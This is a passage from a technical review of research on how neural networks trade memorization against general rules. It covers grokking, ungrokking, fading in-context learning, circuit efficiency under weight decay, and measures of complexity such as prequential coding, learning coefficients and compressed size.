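With two symbols, the complexity penalty is ln T for order 1 and 4 ln T for order 3. If the prompt comes from an order-1 chain, both explanations fit about equally well, so the simple one scores better by 3 ln T, or 17 nats after 300 symbols. If the prompt comes from an order-3 chain and the complex explanation fits better by 0.1 nats per symbol, it overtakes the simple one after about 150 symbols.

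With prompts of 300 symbols, the trained transformers correctly used statistics about the single preceding symbol for order-1 chains and about the last three symbols for order-3 chains. These tests compared different prompts of the same length. When Deora and colleagues varied the length, the networks used the simple statistics on order-1 prompts at every length. That result supports the preference for simplicity more directly than it supports the predicted switch from simple to complex statistics as symbols accumulate.

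The same preference appeared in regression, where half the training tasks used all d coefficients and the other half used only the first d/2. With between d/2 and d noiseless examples from a simple task, both the simple and the complex solution fit the prompt perfectly but predict different values for a new input. The network's predictions were much closer to those of the simple solution.

GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 large language model, behaved similarly on strings of ones and zeros. The simple rule was to copy the first digit, and the complex one was to take the majority of three other digits. When the examples fitted both rules, GPT-4 mostly followed the simple one. When they fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed with that rule more often. Each comparison used only 50 prompts, and copying a digit may be more common in GPT-4's training data as well as simpler.

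Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, explain why ordinary training might produce this behaviour. Suppose a sender transmits a sequence one item at a time, coding each item with predictions learned from the earlier ones. The receiver can learn the same predictions from the same items, so the sender never has to state the prediction strategy. A complicated strategy still makes the message longer, because it takes more items to learn and predictions are poor until then. The message's total length equals the network's total loss on the sequence, so training that lowers this loss favours learning from context in a way that keeps both errors and complexity low.

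Whether a network uses simpler or more complex statistics on a prompt still depends on the tasks it was trained on. When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 chains, the networks used order-3 statistics even on order-1 prompts. They used the simpler statistics for those prompts only if their training data had also included simpler chains.

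## Experiments that vary dataset size in grokking

The experiments on fading in-context learning vary the number of tasks that a network can store. The matching experiment for grokking varies the number of training examples. Varma and colleagues argued that memorizing requires larger weights as the dataset grows, and they tested what this predicts for small transformers. Their oddest prediction was that a network that has already learned the rule will lose it if researchers remove enough of its training data.

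### Circuit efficiency

In this work, a circuit is a mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into outputs. One circuit may apply the rule while another looks up memorized answers, and both contribute to the network's output. That output is a list of logits, one number for each possible answer, which the network converts into probabilities. The further the right answer's logit is above the others, the higher the probability the network assigns to that answer.

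In addition modulo 113 there are 112 wrong answers. If the right answer's logit is higher than each of the others by z, the loss in nats is

$$\ln\left(1+112\,e^{-z}\right)$$

A lead of 5 gives a loss of 0.56, and a lead of 10 gives 0.005. The network picks the right answer in both cases, so its accuracy is 100% either way, but training keeps increasing the lead because the loss is still falling. The simplest way to do that is to make the weights larger. Weight decay pushes the other way, because training then minimizes

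$$L + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α is the strength of the weight decay.

Circuit efficiency is how large a circuit's logits are for a given weight norm. Suppose the rule needs a weight norm of 20 to give the correct logit a lead of 10, and the stored answers need a norm of 30 for the same lead. If the penalty is α/2 times the squared norm, it is 200α for the rule and 450α for the stored answers. Training can therefore reduce the penalty while keeping the loss low by strengthening the rule and weakening the stored answers. Test accuracy then rises even though training accuracy was already perfect.

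Stored answers should need larger weights as the dataset grows, but the rule should not. Weight decay should therefore favour stored answers below the critical dataset size and the rule above it.

Varma and colleagues first checked that these assumptions are enough to produce grokking. They built a toy model from two fixed tables of outputs, one correct on every question and a memorizing one correct only on the training questions, and let training adjust the strength of each. The memorizing table was less efficient, needing twice the weight norm, but it gained strength faster. Test loss stayed high for a while and then fell. When they made the fully correct table less efficient instead, test loss never fell. When both tables gained strength at the same speed, the delay disappeared. In this model, efficiency determines the final solution and speed determines how long training takes to reach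 it. Because the researchers set both properties by hand, the model shows only that the explanation is coherent.

### The weights needed to memorize more

To measure efficiency in real networks, the researchers needed networks that each contained only one kind of circuit. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To get networks that only memorized, they replaced the answers with random ones, which no rule can predict. To get networks that only used the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the output followed the cosine pattern that Nanda and colleagues had found. They varied the dataset size, random starting weights and strength of weight decay, and recorded the weight norm and the logit of the correct answer for each network.

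Networks trained on random answers needed a larger weight norm to reach the same logit when the dataset was larger, but for networks trained on answers that followed the rule, the norm needed did not depend on dataset size. This is the most direct evidence that the complexity penalty for memorizing grows with the dataset, because it comes from measurements of trained networks rather than from counting the bits in a hypothetical lookup table.

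The measurements also varied widely between runs. Networks can implement the rule with different sets of frequencies, some probably more efficient than others, and the starting weights seem to influence which set a network finds. The most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the rule, as the theory requires for small datasets.

Using random answers might overestimate how hard real sums are to memorize, because mirrored pairs such as a + b and b + a no longer share an answer. This makes little difference near the critical dataset size, since a random sample of 1,000 entries contains only about 39 such pairs.

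### Ungrokking

A network that grokked on a large dataset should lose the rule if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. Varma and colleagues named this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table until test accuracy was 100%, then continued training them on a random subset. In modular addition, they used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494, with ten runs each.

Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. Test accuracy also stayed high on the larger subsets, but it fell close to zero on the smallest ones and settled at intermediate values in a narrow range of sizes between them. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks, some involving modular arithmetic and others permutations.

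Networks often forget an old task when they learn a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. But here the smaller dataset contained only examples from the larger one, and the rule gave the correct answer for all of them.

Ungrokking is the strongest result in the study because learning speed can't explain it. A network that starts from random weights might memorize first simply because memorizing is quicker, regardless of which solution needs smaller weights. But in ungrokking, the network gives up a rule it has already learned and that makes no mistakes. The theory can explain this, since on a small dataset memorized answers reach the same confidence as the rule with smaller weights.

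In ungrokking, as in fading in-context learning, a network shifts from a general method to stored information. Fading happens as the network sees more data from a fixed pool of tasks, whereas ungrokking happens when researchers remove data.

The critical size also gives a rough measure of the rule's complexity. Runs that ended with a test accuracy of about 70% had between 800 and 1,000 examples, so the rule takes about as much weight norm as storing that many answers. Storing 900 answers modulo 113 takes about 6,100 bits. Nobody has shown that weight norm and bits rise together, however, so we can't conclude that the network's version of the rule is about 6,000 bits long.

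### Semi-grokking

When the rule and the stored answers are equally efficient, training might choose one of them or keep a mixture. Which it does depends on how fast a circuit's output grows with its weights. In the toy model, multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by $c^{\kappa}$. A circuit with output strength w then has a squared weight norm of $P^2w^{2/\kappa}$, where P is the norm it needs for a strength of 1. Minimizing the total for a fixed combined strength gives, when κ is below 2,

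$$\frac{w_{\text{rule}}}{w_{\text{mem}}} = \left(\frac{P_{\text{mem}}}{P_{\text{rule}}}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

The simulation uses κ = 1.2. At that value, the rule is eight times as strong as the memorizing circuit if the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm, and equally strong if both need the same norm. When κ is above 2, splitting the output between the circuits incurs a larger penalty than using one alone, so the more efficient circuit produces all the output.

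A mixture should produce semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late but levels off well below 100%. The theory allows this but does not require it. To look for it, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. In the example they show, test accuracy rose late and settled at 83%. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in this state.

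Many others paused at a middling accuracy before changing again. One network trained on 1,532 examples, 12% of the table, reached a test accuracy of about 55% after 8 million passes through the data, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that it had found a more efficient version of the rule. They also guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully with more training. These six runs might still have been changing, so they are much weaker evidence than the ungrokking results.

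The two experiments also give different critical sizes. One network that started from random weights reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 examples, while the ungrokking runs that ended at that accuracy used fewer than half as many. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point would make no difference. When Varma and colleagues compared the two kinds of run on small datasets, the networks that had started with the rule always ended with a lower training loss, so the networks that started from random weights had not found the best solution available. The researchers call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

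### The strength of weight decay

The theory predicts that stronger weight decay leaves the critical dataset size unchanged. Both circuits fit the training data, so the comparison is between their weight penalties, and the weight decay strength α multiplies both. Doubling α doubles the difference between the penalties without changing which is smaller. This holds as long as the outputs of both circuits grow with their weights in the same way.

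In the ungrokking runs, changing the strength of weight decay barely changed the curve of test accuracy against dataset size, and the same was true on most of the other tasks. Predicting this was risky, because the opposite result would have seemed just as natural. In Raventós and colleagues' regression task, however, the strength of weight decay did matter, because the memorizing strategy there also has a lower loss, which trades off against its higher penalty.

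A later experiment appears to contradict the prediction. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks without attention on modular addition and division, with 384 combinations of settings. Nearly all grokked within 150,000 steps at a weight decay of 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that weak weight decay leaves the memorized solution stable, however long training continues.

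A limit of 150,000 steps cannot show this. In Kataria's formula, the time to grokking is proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −0.64, so reducing weight decay tenfold makes grokking take about 4.4 times as long. A network that groks after 40,000 steps at a weight decay of 1 would need about 175,000 at 0.1, and the experiment would record a failure. All the datasets also contained at least 30% of the table, far more than the critical size in the ungrokking runs. The results are consistent with each other if weight decay changes how soon a network stops relying on stored answers but has little effect on whether it eventually does.

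### How much a network can store

The theory assumes that a memorizing solution becomes more complex with each new example. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) checked this without relying on weight norm in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained GPT-style transformers with 100,000 to 20 million weights on strings of random symbols. Each string had 64 symbols from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured memorization as the number of bits that a network's predictions saved when encoding the strings.

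Networks with enough capacity memorized small datasets completely, storing all 704 bits of each string. On larger datasets, the total stored stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per weight. One network with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Given 100,000 strings, it stored an average of only about 250 bits of each. The assumption that each example takes a constant number of bits to memorize therefore holds until the network is full. After that, the amount stored stays the same and errors increase.

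The figure of 3.6 bits per weight does not hold for all networks. Allen-Zhu and Li found in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) that networks that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight. Song and Ye's estimate was lower, at 0.785, possibly because they used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When Morris and colleagues stored weights as 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, their estimate rose only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added precision held no memorized data.

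Morris and colleagues found that, for networks trained on ordinary text, the loss on new text began to fall only when the dataset contained more bits than the network could store. One explanation they consider is that a full network has to save space by using what different passages have in common. They call this grokking, but they compared networks trained on different amounts of text, whereas grokking usually means a late change within one training run.

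Judging by the sizes of its layers, the transformer that Varma and colleagues trained had about 226,000 weights. Even at 0.785 bits per weight, it could store about 177,000 bits, twice the content of the full addition table. At the critical dataset size, the stored answers would take up less than 4% of that capacity. A lack of space therefore doesn't explain why the network stopped memorizing, and a penalty on each stored answer fits the result much better.

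### Data, network size and the time to generalize

Adding data also changes how long each solution takes to learn. Song and Ye measured this on modular division with ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, using half of each table for training. For each network size, they recorded how many training passes a network needed to memorize an equal amount of random data and how many it needed to generalize on the real task.

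The memorizing time depended almost entirely on f, the share of the network's capacity that the random data would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\,e^{11.1 f}$$

Data that fill 10% of the capacity take about 37 passes, data that fill 20% take about 110, and data that fill 40% take about 1,000. In these networks, an extra example therefore increases training time as well as weight norm. Image classifiers can behave differently. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) gave images random labels and found that a network could need to see each image fewer times as the dataset grew. Networks that memorized the same labels from different starting weights also made different predictions on new images. Both findings suggest that a memorizing network is more than a table with independent entries, although neither concerns the size of its weights.

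In Song and Ye's experiments, small networks learned the division rule before they could memorize the training set, even when they had enough capacity to store all the answers, so they generalized without delay. As the networks got larger, memorizing sped up more than generalizing did, and beyond a certain size every run memorized first and generalized later. The size at which memorizing and generalizing took equal time ranked the ten moduli in almost the same order as the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988, but grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller. The comparison is also partly circular, because the generalizing time and the delay were measured from the same runs. When Song and Ye varied the weight decay, they could locate both sizes in only 19 of 42 cases, and the gap between the sizes changed with the weight decay.

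A larger modulus gives a larger table, which slows memorizing. Song and Ye used fits to their ten moduli to predict that no network size would grok in every run above a modulus of about 168. They found five exceptions at moduli between 173 and 191, but none among the network sizes they tested at 193, 197 and 199. Networks trained on these large tables still generalize, but many do so without memorizing first. Grokking therefore occurs in a middle range of dataset sizes, above those where the network only memorizes and below those where it learns the rule before it finishes memorizing.

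Within the middle range, more data usually shortens the time to grokking. In Kataria's experiments, doubling the share of the table used for training cut that time by a factor of about four. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, So, Lee and No trained transformers on a genetics task to test whether this trend continues. The networks received two strings of five DNA letters and had to output a 6 × 6 table of alignment scores, determined by a fixed rule. The training sets contained between 200 and 100,000 of the roughly one million possible inputs. Networks needed the fewest training steps to reach high accuracy on new inputs when the dataset was of intermediate size, and needed more steps when it was larger. On three-digit multiplication, more data helped at first and then made little difference.

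Their next experiment measured rule learning and memorizing in the same network. They added four random bits to the correct output for each training input, and the network could learn these bits only by memorizing them. On small datasets, the network learned the score tables and the random bits at about the same pace. On large ones, it learned the whole table before the four bits, and the bits took longer to learn as the dataset grew. So a network can fit a rule that applies to every example faster than a few bits that apply to only one.

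Part of the slowdown may occur because accidental clues to the answer weaken as the dataset grows. To examine this, Lee and No also used a grid task called Rule 90, in which each new cell is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours in the row above is 1. With perfectly balanced data, one neighbour alone doesn't help predict the answer. A small random sample is never perfectly balanced, so a single neighbour helps slightly, but less as the sample grows. When Lee and No deliberately trained networks on rows with too many ones, the networks learned the rule faster, even though the test rows were balanced.

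These slowdowns are measured in training steps, each of which used a fixed number of examples. In the DNA task, 50,000 steps of 160 examples amount to 4,000 passes through a dataset of 2,000 examples but only 80 passes through one of 100,000. More data still helped when training is measured in passes. Learning the rule more slowly also doesn't mean that the rule has become less favored, since the critical dataset size concerns which solution wins, not how soon.

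### Weight norm as a measure of complexity

Varma and colleagues use weight norm as the complexity penalty in all their predictions. Some later measurements support this choice. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) compared five networks of the same width and found that their average weight size at grokking was similar, with a standard deviation of about 15% of the mean. In 14 of Kataria's runs, the median weight norm at grokking was 42% of its value just after the network memorized the training set.

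However, grokking does not require the weight norm to fall. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a student transformer to copy the output probabilities of another that had already grokked with a different modulus. The student learned its own task from 20% of the table, without weight decay and while its weight norm was rising. Ordinary training on the same data failed even after 30,000 iterations. *When Data Falls Short* describes about 25% of the table as a critical threshold below which generalization is impossible, but one of Varma and colleagues' networks generalized fully from 12% after 18 million passes, so the 25% threshold probably reflects the length of training. The student received more information per example than an ordinary network does, so its success doesn't contradict the idea of a critical dataset size.

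Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, offer a more general explanation. They replaced weight decay with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, or with one that makes the network's weight matrices combinations of a few simple patterns. Both produced grokking on addition modulo 97, and with the first penalty the weight norm grew while the network generalized. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the delay is proportional to

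$$\frac{1}{\text{learning rate}\times\text{strength of the penalty}}$$

so halving either doubles the wait. The penalty has to suit the task. When the correct solution had only a few nonzero coefficients, weight decay still produced a sudden late change, but the network did not generalize.

This extends the complexity account beyond weight norm, but it also makes the account easier to defend without testing it. If grokking occurs under any penalty that is low for the general rule, researchers can always find a suitable penalty after seeing the result. Varma and colleagues avoided this by choosing their measure first and deriving new predictions from it. They acknowledge that grokking without weight decay leaves their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent has a weaker built-in bias toward efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain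 why grokking is slower without weight decay but still possible, though their experiments did not test this suggestion.

The sharp change at a critical size may also depend on the task. Modular addition has an exact rule, and Varma and colleagues assume there is no intermediate solution between that rule and a memorized table of answers. A language model has to combine spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic, and each of these can involve many partial rules that differ in complexity and in how fast they are learned. As the data grow, such a model might replace its memorized answers a few at a time, with no single dataset size at which it switches from memorizing to generalizing.

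## Experiments that measure complexity separately

Suppose a network learns the rule "add -s" early and the exception "children" late, and a theorist concludes that the exception is more complex because it came later. If the theorist then explains the order by a preference for simplicity, no learning order could contradict the explanation, because the theorist would have called the exception simple if the network had learned it first.

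To avoid this circularity, researchers have to measure complexity without using the switch they want to explain. Wurgaft and colleagues did this by compressing a written program for each strategy. But a transformer doesn't run that program, and they also fitted an exponent that controls how much complexity matters. Other researchers have measured complexity using the networks themselves.

### Prequential coding

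Marty and colleagues estimated complexity with prequential coding, in which a sender transmits answers one at a time, as in Elmoznino and colleagues' account of learning within a prompt. Here the sender codes each answer with a network that both sides have trained on the earlier answers, so the receiver also ends up with the final network.

The message therefore contains the information needed to build the network as well as the answers. To separate the two, the researchers subtract the bits that the answers would have taken if both sides had started with the final network:

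$$K \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}(\ell_i-\ell_N)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss of a network on example $i$ after training only on the earlier examples, and $\ell_N$ is the loss of the final network. On a graph of loss against the number of examples, K is the area between the curve and its final level.

Suppose a network's loss on new images averages 1 bit per image for the first 500 images, 0.6 bits for the next 1,500 and 0.2 bits after that. The complexity of its strategy is the total loss in excess of the final 0.2 bits per image, which is 0.8 × 500 + 0.4 × 1,500 = 1,000 bits. If another strategy takes ten times as many images to reach each stage, its complexity is 10,000 bits.

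An exact calculation would require training a new network for every example. Marty and colleagues instead trained networks at a few dataset sizes, spaced increasingly far apart, and used each network to encode all the images up to the next size. This still took so much computation that they used only simple images and small networks with two hidden layers.

### Predicting when a classifier changes cues

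The task is to tell small handwritten digits (0 to 4) from large ones (5 to 9). The images come from two sources. In the first, small digits are green and large digits are red, and in the second the colours are reversed.

In one experiment, 75% of the images came from the first source and there were no watermarks. A network that relied on colour could get 75% of the answers right, with a loss of 0.81 bits per image. A network that relied on the digit's shape could get every answer right, but shape was harder to learn.

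In another experiment, the two sources were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers changed 15% of the labels to the wrong class, so a network that used shape could not exceed 85% accuracy or get its loss below 0.61 bits. Each image carried one of its source's 50 watermark patterns. A network that memorized these patterns could identify the source and use it to interpret the colour. This strategy could predict every label, including the wrong ones, because the researchers chose the colours to match the labels after changing them.

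To measure the complexity of using one cue, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other cues in the training images so that only that cue was informative. They calculated each cue's description length from this complexity and the loss on the original mixture of images. They also included partly trained networks, because a network can learn the rough shapes of digits before it learns the details of handwriting. The predicted switch point is the dataset size at which the cue with the shortest description changes.

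To find the actual switch, they trained new networks on the original mixture at many dataset sizes. They then shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. A large fall meant that the network relied on that cue. The switch was the dataset size at which shuffling one cue began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

Across all the settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976, and the predicted sizes were close to the observed ones. The networks changed more gradually than the theory predicts, and near a switch they used both cues. Marty and colleagues attribute this to hybrid strategies, which they left out of their calculation.

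Making colour less reliable made the switch to shape happen earlier. Adding more watermark patterns should delay the switch to watermarks. Marty and colleagues write in the caption of their results chart that greater complexity makes the switch happen earlier, but in the text they write that greater complexity delays it, as the theory requires. The caption is probably a mistake, because its sentence about less reliable cues ends with the same words.

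### When more data help and then harm

As with the bird photographs, adding data can make the network switch first from a shortcut to a reliable cue and later to an unreliable one. For images from unfamiliar sources, the useful dataset sizes are those between the two switches, where the network relies on shape instead of colour or watermarks.

For example, suppose the three strategies have these complexities and losses:

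| Strategy | Complexity (bits) | Loss (bits per image) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.8 |
| Shape | 2,000 | 0.6 |
| Watermark and colour | 20,000 | 0.3 |

The network should switch from colour to shape at 1,900/0.2 = 9,500 images and from shape to watermarks at 18,000/0.3 = 60,000 images. Collecting more data is useful up to 9,500 images and harmful beyond 60,000.

The window in which the network prefers shape can also disappear. If there were fewer watermark patterns and the complexity of using them fell to 4,000 bits, the network would switch directly from colour to watermarks at 7,800 images.

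Marty and colleagues infer that limiting the training data can sometimes make a network more reliable. They tested the two edges of the window in separate experiments, one without watermarks and one in which colour alone was useless, so they did not show a network passing through the whole window on one kind of data. In the watermark experiment, however, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell, which is the less intuitive half of the prediction.

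### Simple as quickly learned

Prequential coding brings back part of the circularity, because it counts a strategy as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. If a network needs 10,000 images to learn the watermarks when they are the only useful cue, it is unlikely to rely on them after 1,000 images when other cues compete. Any theory in which networks use whatever they have enough data to learn would predict a similar order of strategies.

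The comparison is still informative because the prediction also depends on the loss gap. Changing the reliability of colour changed when the network switched to shape, by about the amount the theory predicts, even though it does not affect how many images a network needs to learn shape when the colours are shuffled.

The number of watermark patterns also measures complexity independently of how any network learns. Storing 50 patterns of 32 black or white pixels takes 1,600 bits, and storing 100 takes 3,200. But with more patterns, each one appears in fewer images, so a theory based on learning speed would predict the same delay.

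"Quickly" here refers to the number of examples, not the number of training steps. Suppose a network cannot predict new sums modulo 113 until it has 2,000 training examples, and until then gives all 113 answers the same probability. The rule's complexity is then about 2,000 × log₂ 113 ≈ 13,600 bits, whether the network needs ten thousand steps to learn it or a million. But Marty and colleagues stopped training when the loss had not improved enough for three passes through the data. A network might therefore never reach a solution that appears only after long training, so the rule in a grokking task could seem more complex than it is.

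Prequential coding also assigns almost no complexity to memorized answers that never recur. A table of training answers doesn't help predict the answers to new questions, so the loss on new examples never falls and there is no excess loss to add up. The method counts the answers' bits as data instead. It can measure the complexity of memorizing the watermarks because they do recur.

The estimates also depend on the learner. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains some of the information needed for complex strategies, so it should adopt them with less data. If so, researchers would have to remeasure a strategy's complexity for each kind of network.

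### Paths towards and away from ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient, the complexity term in the free energy formula, for transformers trained on the regression task. This measure doesn't depend on how many examples a network needs.

Their main transformers had two layers and 2.65 million parameters. They trained one on each of 23 pools, ranging in size from one task to 32,768, and another on new tasks throughout. Each pool contained all the tasks in the smaller pools, so every network trained on a pool had seen the same first task. The researchers could therefore compare all the networks on sequences from that task.

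The researchers recorded 8,192 predictions from each network, 16 for each of 512 sequences, at about 2,200 points during training. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most, reduced these predictions to a path on a two-dimensional map. One axis roughly followed training progress. The other corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and the memorizing strategy, although the researchers had not given the method either formula.

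On this map, networks with very small pools of tasks went straight to the memorizing strategy. As the pools grew, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning back. Networks with 182 or 256 tasks ended between the two strategies, and those with 362 or more went to ridge regression and stayed there.

The two axes captured only 27.5% of the variation in the predictions. Carroll and colleagues also warn that this kind of map can show bends even for random movement. They trust the bends here because the loss on new tasks stopped falling and began to rise at the same points in training. This happened at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128.

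### Learning coefficients and the size of the pool

To estimate the coefficient, the researchers started from a network's trained weights and took thousands of small, partly random steps around them. They then compared the average loss at these nearby settings with the loss at the starting point:

$$\hat{\lambda} = 30\times(\text{average loss nearby}-\text{loss at the trained weights})$$

The factor of 30 is a setting of the method. If many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, the average rises little and the estimate is low.

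The two strategies are formulas with no weights to vary, so Carroll and colleagues could not measure their complexity directly. Instead, they used the networks from the end of training on small task pools to represent the memorizing strategy, and the network trained on new tasks throughout to represent ridge regression.

The theory had predicted that memorizing would be simpler than ridge regression for very small pools and more complex for larger ones. In line with this, the estimated coefficient of the memorizing networks rose with pool size and passed the value for ridge regression at about the pool size where fading began. This is good evidence for the theory because the estimates came from the end of training and did not use the time at which a network changed strategy.

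Above 32 tasks, however, the coefficient levelled off, which was unexpected because fully memorizing 128 tasks should need more precise weights than memorizing 32. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks only approximated the memorizing strategy for these larger pools.

The loss gap between the two ideal strategies kept shrinking, which could delay fading in larger pools even if complexity stopped rising. But the estimates no longer support the claim that greater complexity adds to the delay. If the networks stored the tasks imperfectly, their real loss gap would also differ from the one calculated from the formulas.

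The estimates are least reliable for networks at the end of training on small pools, where the random steps had not fully settled. These networks are among the most important because they represent the memorizing strategy. Carroll and colleagues also did not combine the loss and the coefficient to predict the training step at which each network would switch strategies, as Marty and colleagues did for dataset size. The evidence therefore supports the order of events and the effect of pool size, but not a crossover at a particular step.

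The researchers also estimated the coefficient throughout training. For some of the smaller pools that produced fading, it rose sharply around when the loss on new tasks was lowest, as a change to a more complex strategy would require. For larger pools, the rise was weak or absent. The coefficient also fell late in training in all the networks, which may have hidden a rise.

An earlier study of a similar transformer linked such a fall to many internal weights shrinking to zero. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could make the network harder to change, which might explain why networks trained on large pools of tasks never moved away from ridge regression. Too little training seems a weaker explanation, because in their experiment with 362 tasks, the loss on new tasks was lowest at about step 28,000, with more than 120,000 steps remaining.

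### Learning coefficients in grokking

For the theory to explain grokking, the final rule must have a lower coefficient than the memorized answers. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with networks that have no attention and a single hidden layer whose units square their inputs. These networks are simple enough for exact formulas.

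For addition modulo p, they derived a coefficient for the rule of

$$\lambda_{\text{rule}}=\frac{h_{\text{active}}(3p-1)}{2}$$

where $h_{\text{active}}$ is the number of hidden units that affect the output. With p = 53, each unit has 159 weights. One of them is redundant, because doubling a unit's input weights and dividing its output weights by four changes nothing. Each active unit therefore adds 158/2 = 79 to the coefficient.

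For the memorizing solution, they assumed that the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and only the output weights learn. With 1,024 hidden units, its coefficient is then between about 2,800 and 27,100. If the rule used all 1,024 units, its coefficient would be about 80,900, making it the more complex solution. The rule is certain to be simpler than memorizing only if it uses 35 units or fewer, and it cannot be simpler if it uses more than 343.

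The formulas therefore don't establish which solution is simpler. They also aren't comparable, because the formula for memorizing leaves out the weights of the hidden layer. Its derivation assumes that the memorizing solution fits the full addition table, but a network that has only memorized gets most of the test questions wrong.

The measurements support the theory better. Cullen and colleagues trained on 40% of the table and estimated the coefficient throughout, using only the training examples. The estimate closely followed the loss on unseen equations, rising while the network memorized and falling as it generalized. The same pattern appeared with other moduli, network widths and training settings. Higher learning rates produced a lower peak and a shorter delay before generalization.

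But wider networks ended with higher coefficients, roughly in proportion to their width, even though all of them learned addition modulo 53. A wider network apparently spreads the rule over more units instead of leaving the extra ones unused. The coefficient therefore measures how complex a solution is within a particular network, and the task has no single coefficient of its own.

The estimates also depend heavily on the method's settings. When Cullen and colleagues varied how closely the random steps had to stay to the trained weights, the estimate for the same network changed by orders of magnitude. They kept the settings constant within their experiments, so a rise or fall in the estimates is more trustworthy than the values themselves.

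*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested the estimator on models whose coefficients are known. For linear networks that pass 100 numbers through a narrower layer, a curve fitted to the estimates was about 12% below the theoretical values. The estimates were also too low for polynomials, especially when the inputs were close to zero.

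Two different polynomials can never agree on an entire interval, although Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to an interval makes them the same function. A likelier explanation is that high powers of small numbers nearly vanish. For an input of 0.5, the 100th power is about $10^{-30}$, so changing its coefficient has almost no effect on the loss. The estimator therefore treats the coefficient as adding no complexity, while the exact theory still counts it.

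Lakkapragada also tested whether free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Those with a larger fall in free energy tended to grok sooner, but the relationship was weak. Free energy determines which solution the theory predicts, but it may be of little use for predicting when training will reach that solution.

### Compressing the network during grokking

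The third approach is to measure how small a file can hold the network. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* applies this to transformers that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113.

Ordinary file compression works badly on network weights because they contain many random digits left over from their starting values and training. The researchers therefore replaced each weight matrix with a combination of fewer patterns where this saved space, rounded the remaining numbers, and only then compressed the result with a standard program. They searched for the smallest file that changed the training loss by less than 1. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

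The compressed size rose while the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. This fits the calculation that stored answers take more bits than a rule once the training set is large enough. Without a penalty on the weights, the networks memorized, stayed complex and did not generalize. They might have generalized with longer training, since Power and colleagues' network did so without weight decay after nearly a million steps.

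The main experiments are also circular, because training encouraged the structure that the compression method uses. The researchers trained the networks with weight decay, random noise in the weights, and a penalty on matrices that combine many patterns. The noise makes it easier to round the weights, and the penalty makes it easier to replace a matrix with fewer patterns. These training choices cannot explain why complexity rose first, but they may have made the later fall larger.

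The result also depends on good compression. Compressing the weights without simplifying them produced a file size that hardly changed during training. With rounding alone, the rise and fall in complexity appeared in networks trained with the new penalty, but not in networks trained on addition and subtraction with ordinary weight decay.

Allowing the loss to change by 1 nat is also generous, since guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7 nats. The compressed network may therefore be much less accurate than the original. The rise and fall still appeared when the researchers allowed larger or smaller changes.

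### Where the measures disagree

| Measure | What counts as simple | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential coding | a strategy that a network learns from few examples | gives almost no complexity to memorized answers that never recur |
| Local learning coefficient | a solution whose weights can vary without raising the loss | depends on the network's width and the settings of the estimator |
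| Compressed size | a network that still works after rounding and simplification | depends on the compression method and the permitted error |

The local learning coefficient and compressed size both fell when networks grokked. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods work differently, but they are not fully independent, since both measure how much detail the weights need. Prequential coding would give a different result for the same run because it would count most of the memorized answers as data.

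The coefficient can also rank a memorizing network as simpler than a generalizing one. Lakkapragada mentions a test on sine waves in which a wide network that memorized had a lower coefficient than a small generalizing model built from sine waves. The wide network had so many redundant weights that most changes to its weights made little difference. The two models had different designs, so this doesn't contradict the results for grokking within one network. It resembles Lau and colleagues' invented model, in which a lookup table had a lower coefficient than a much shorter rule.

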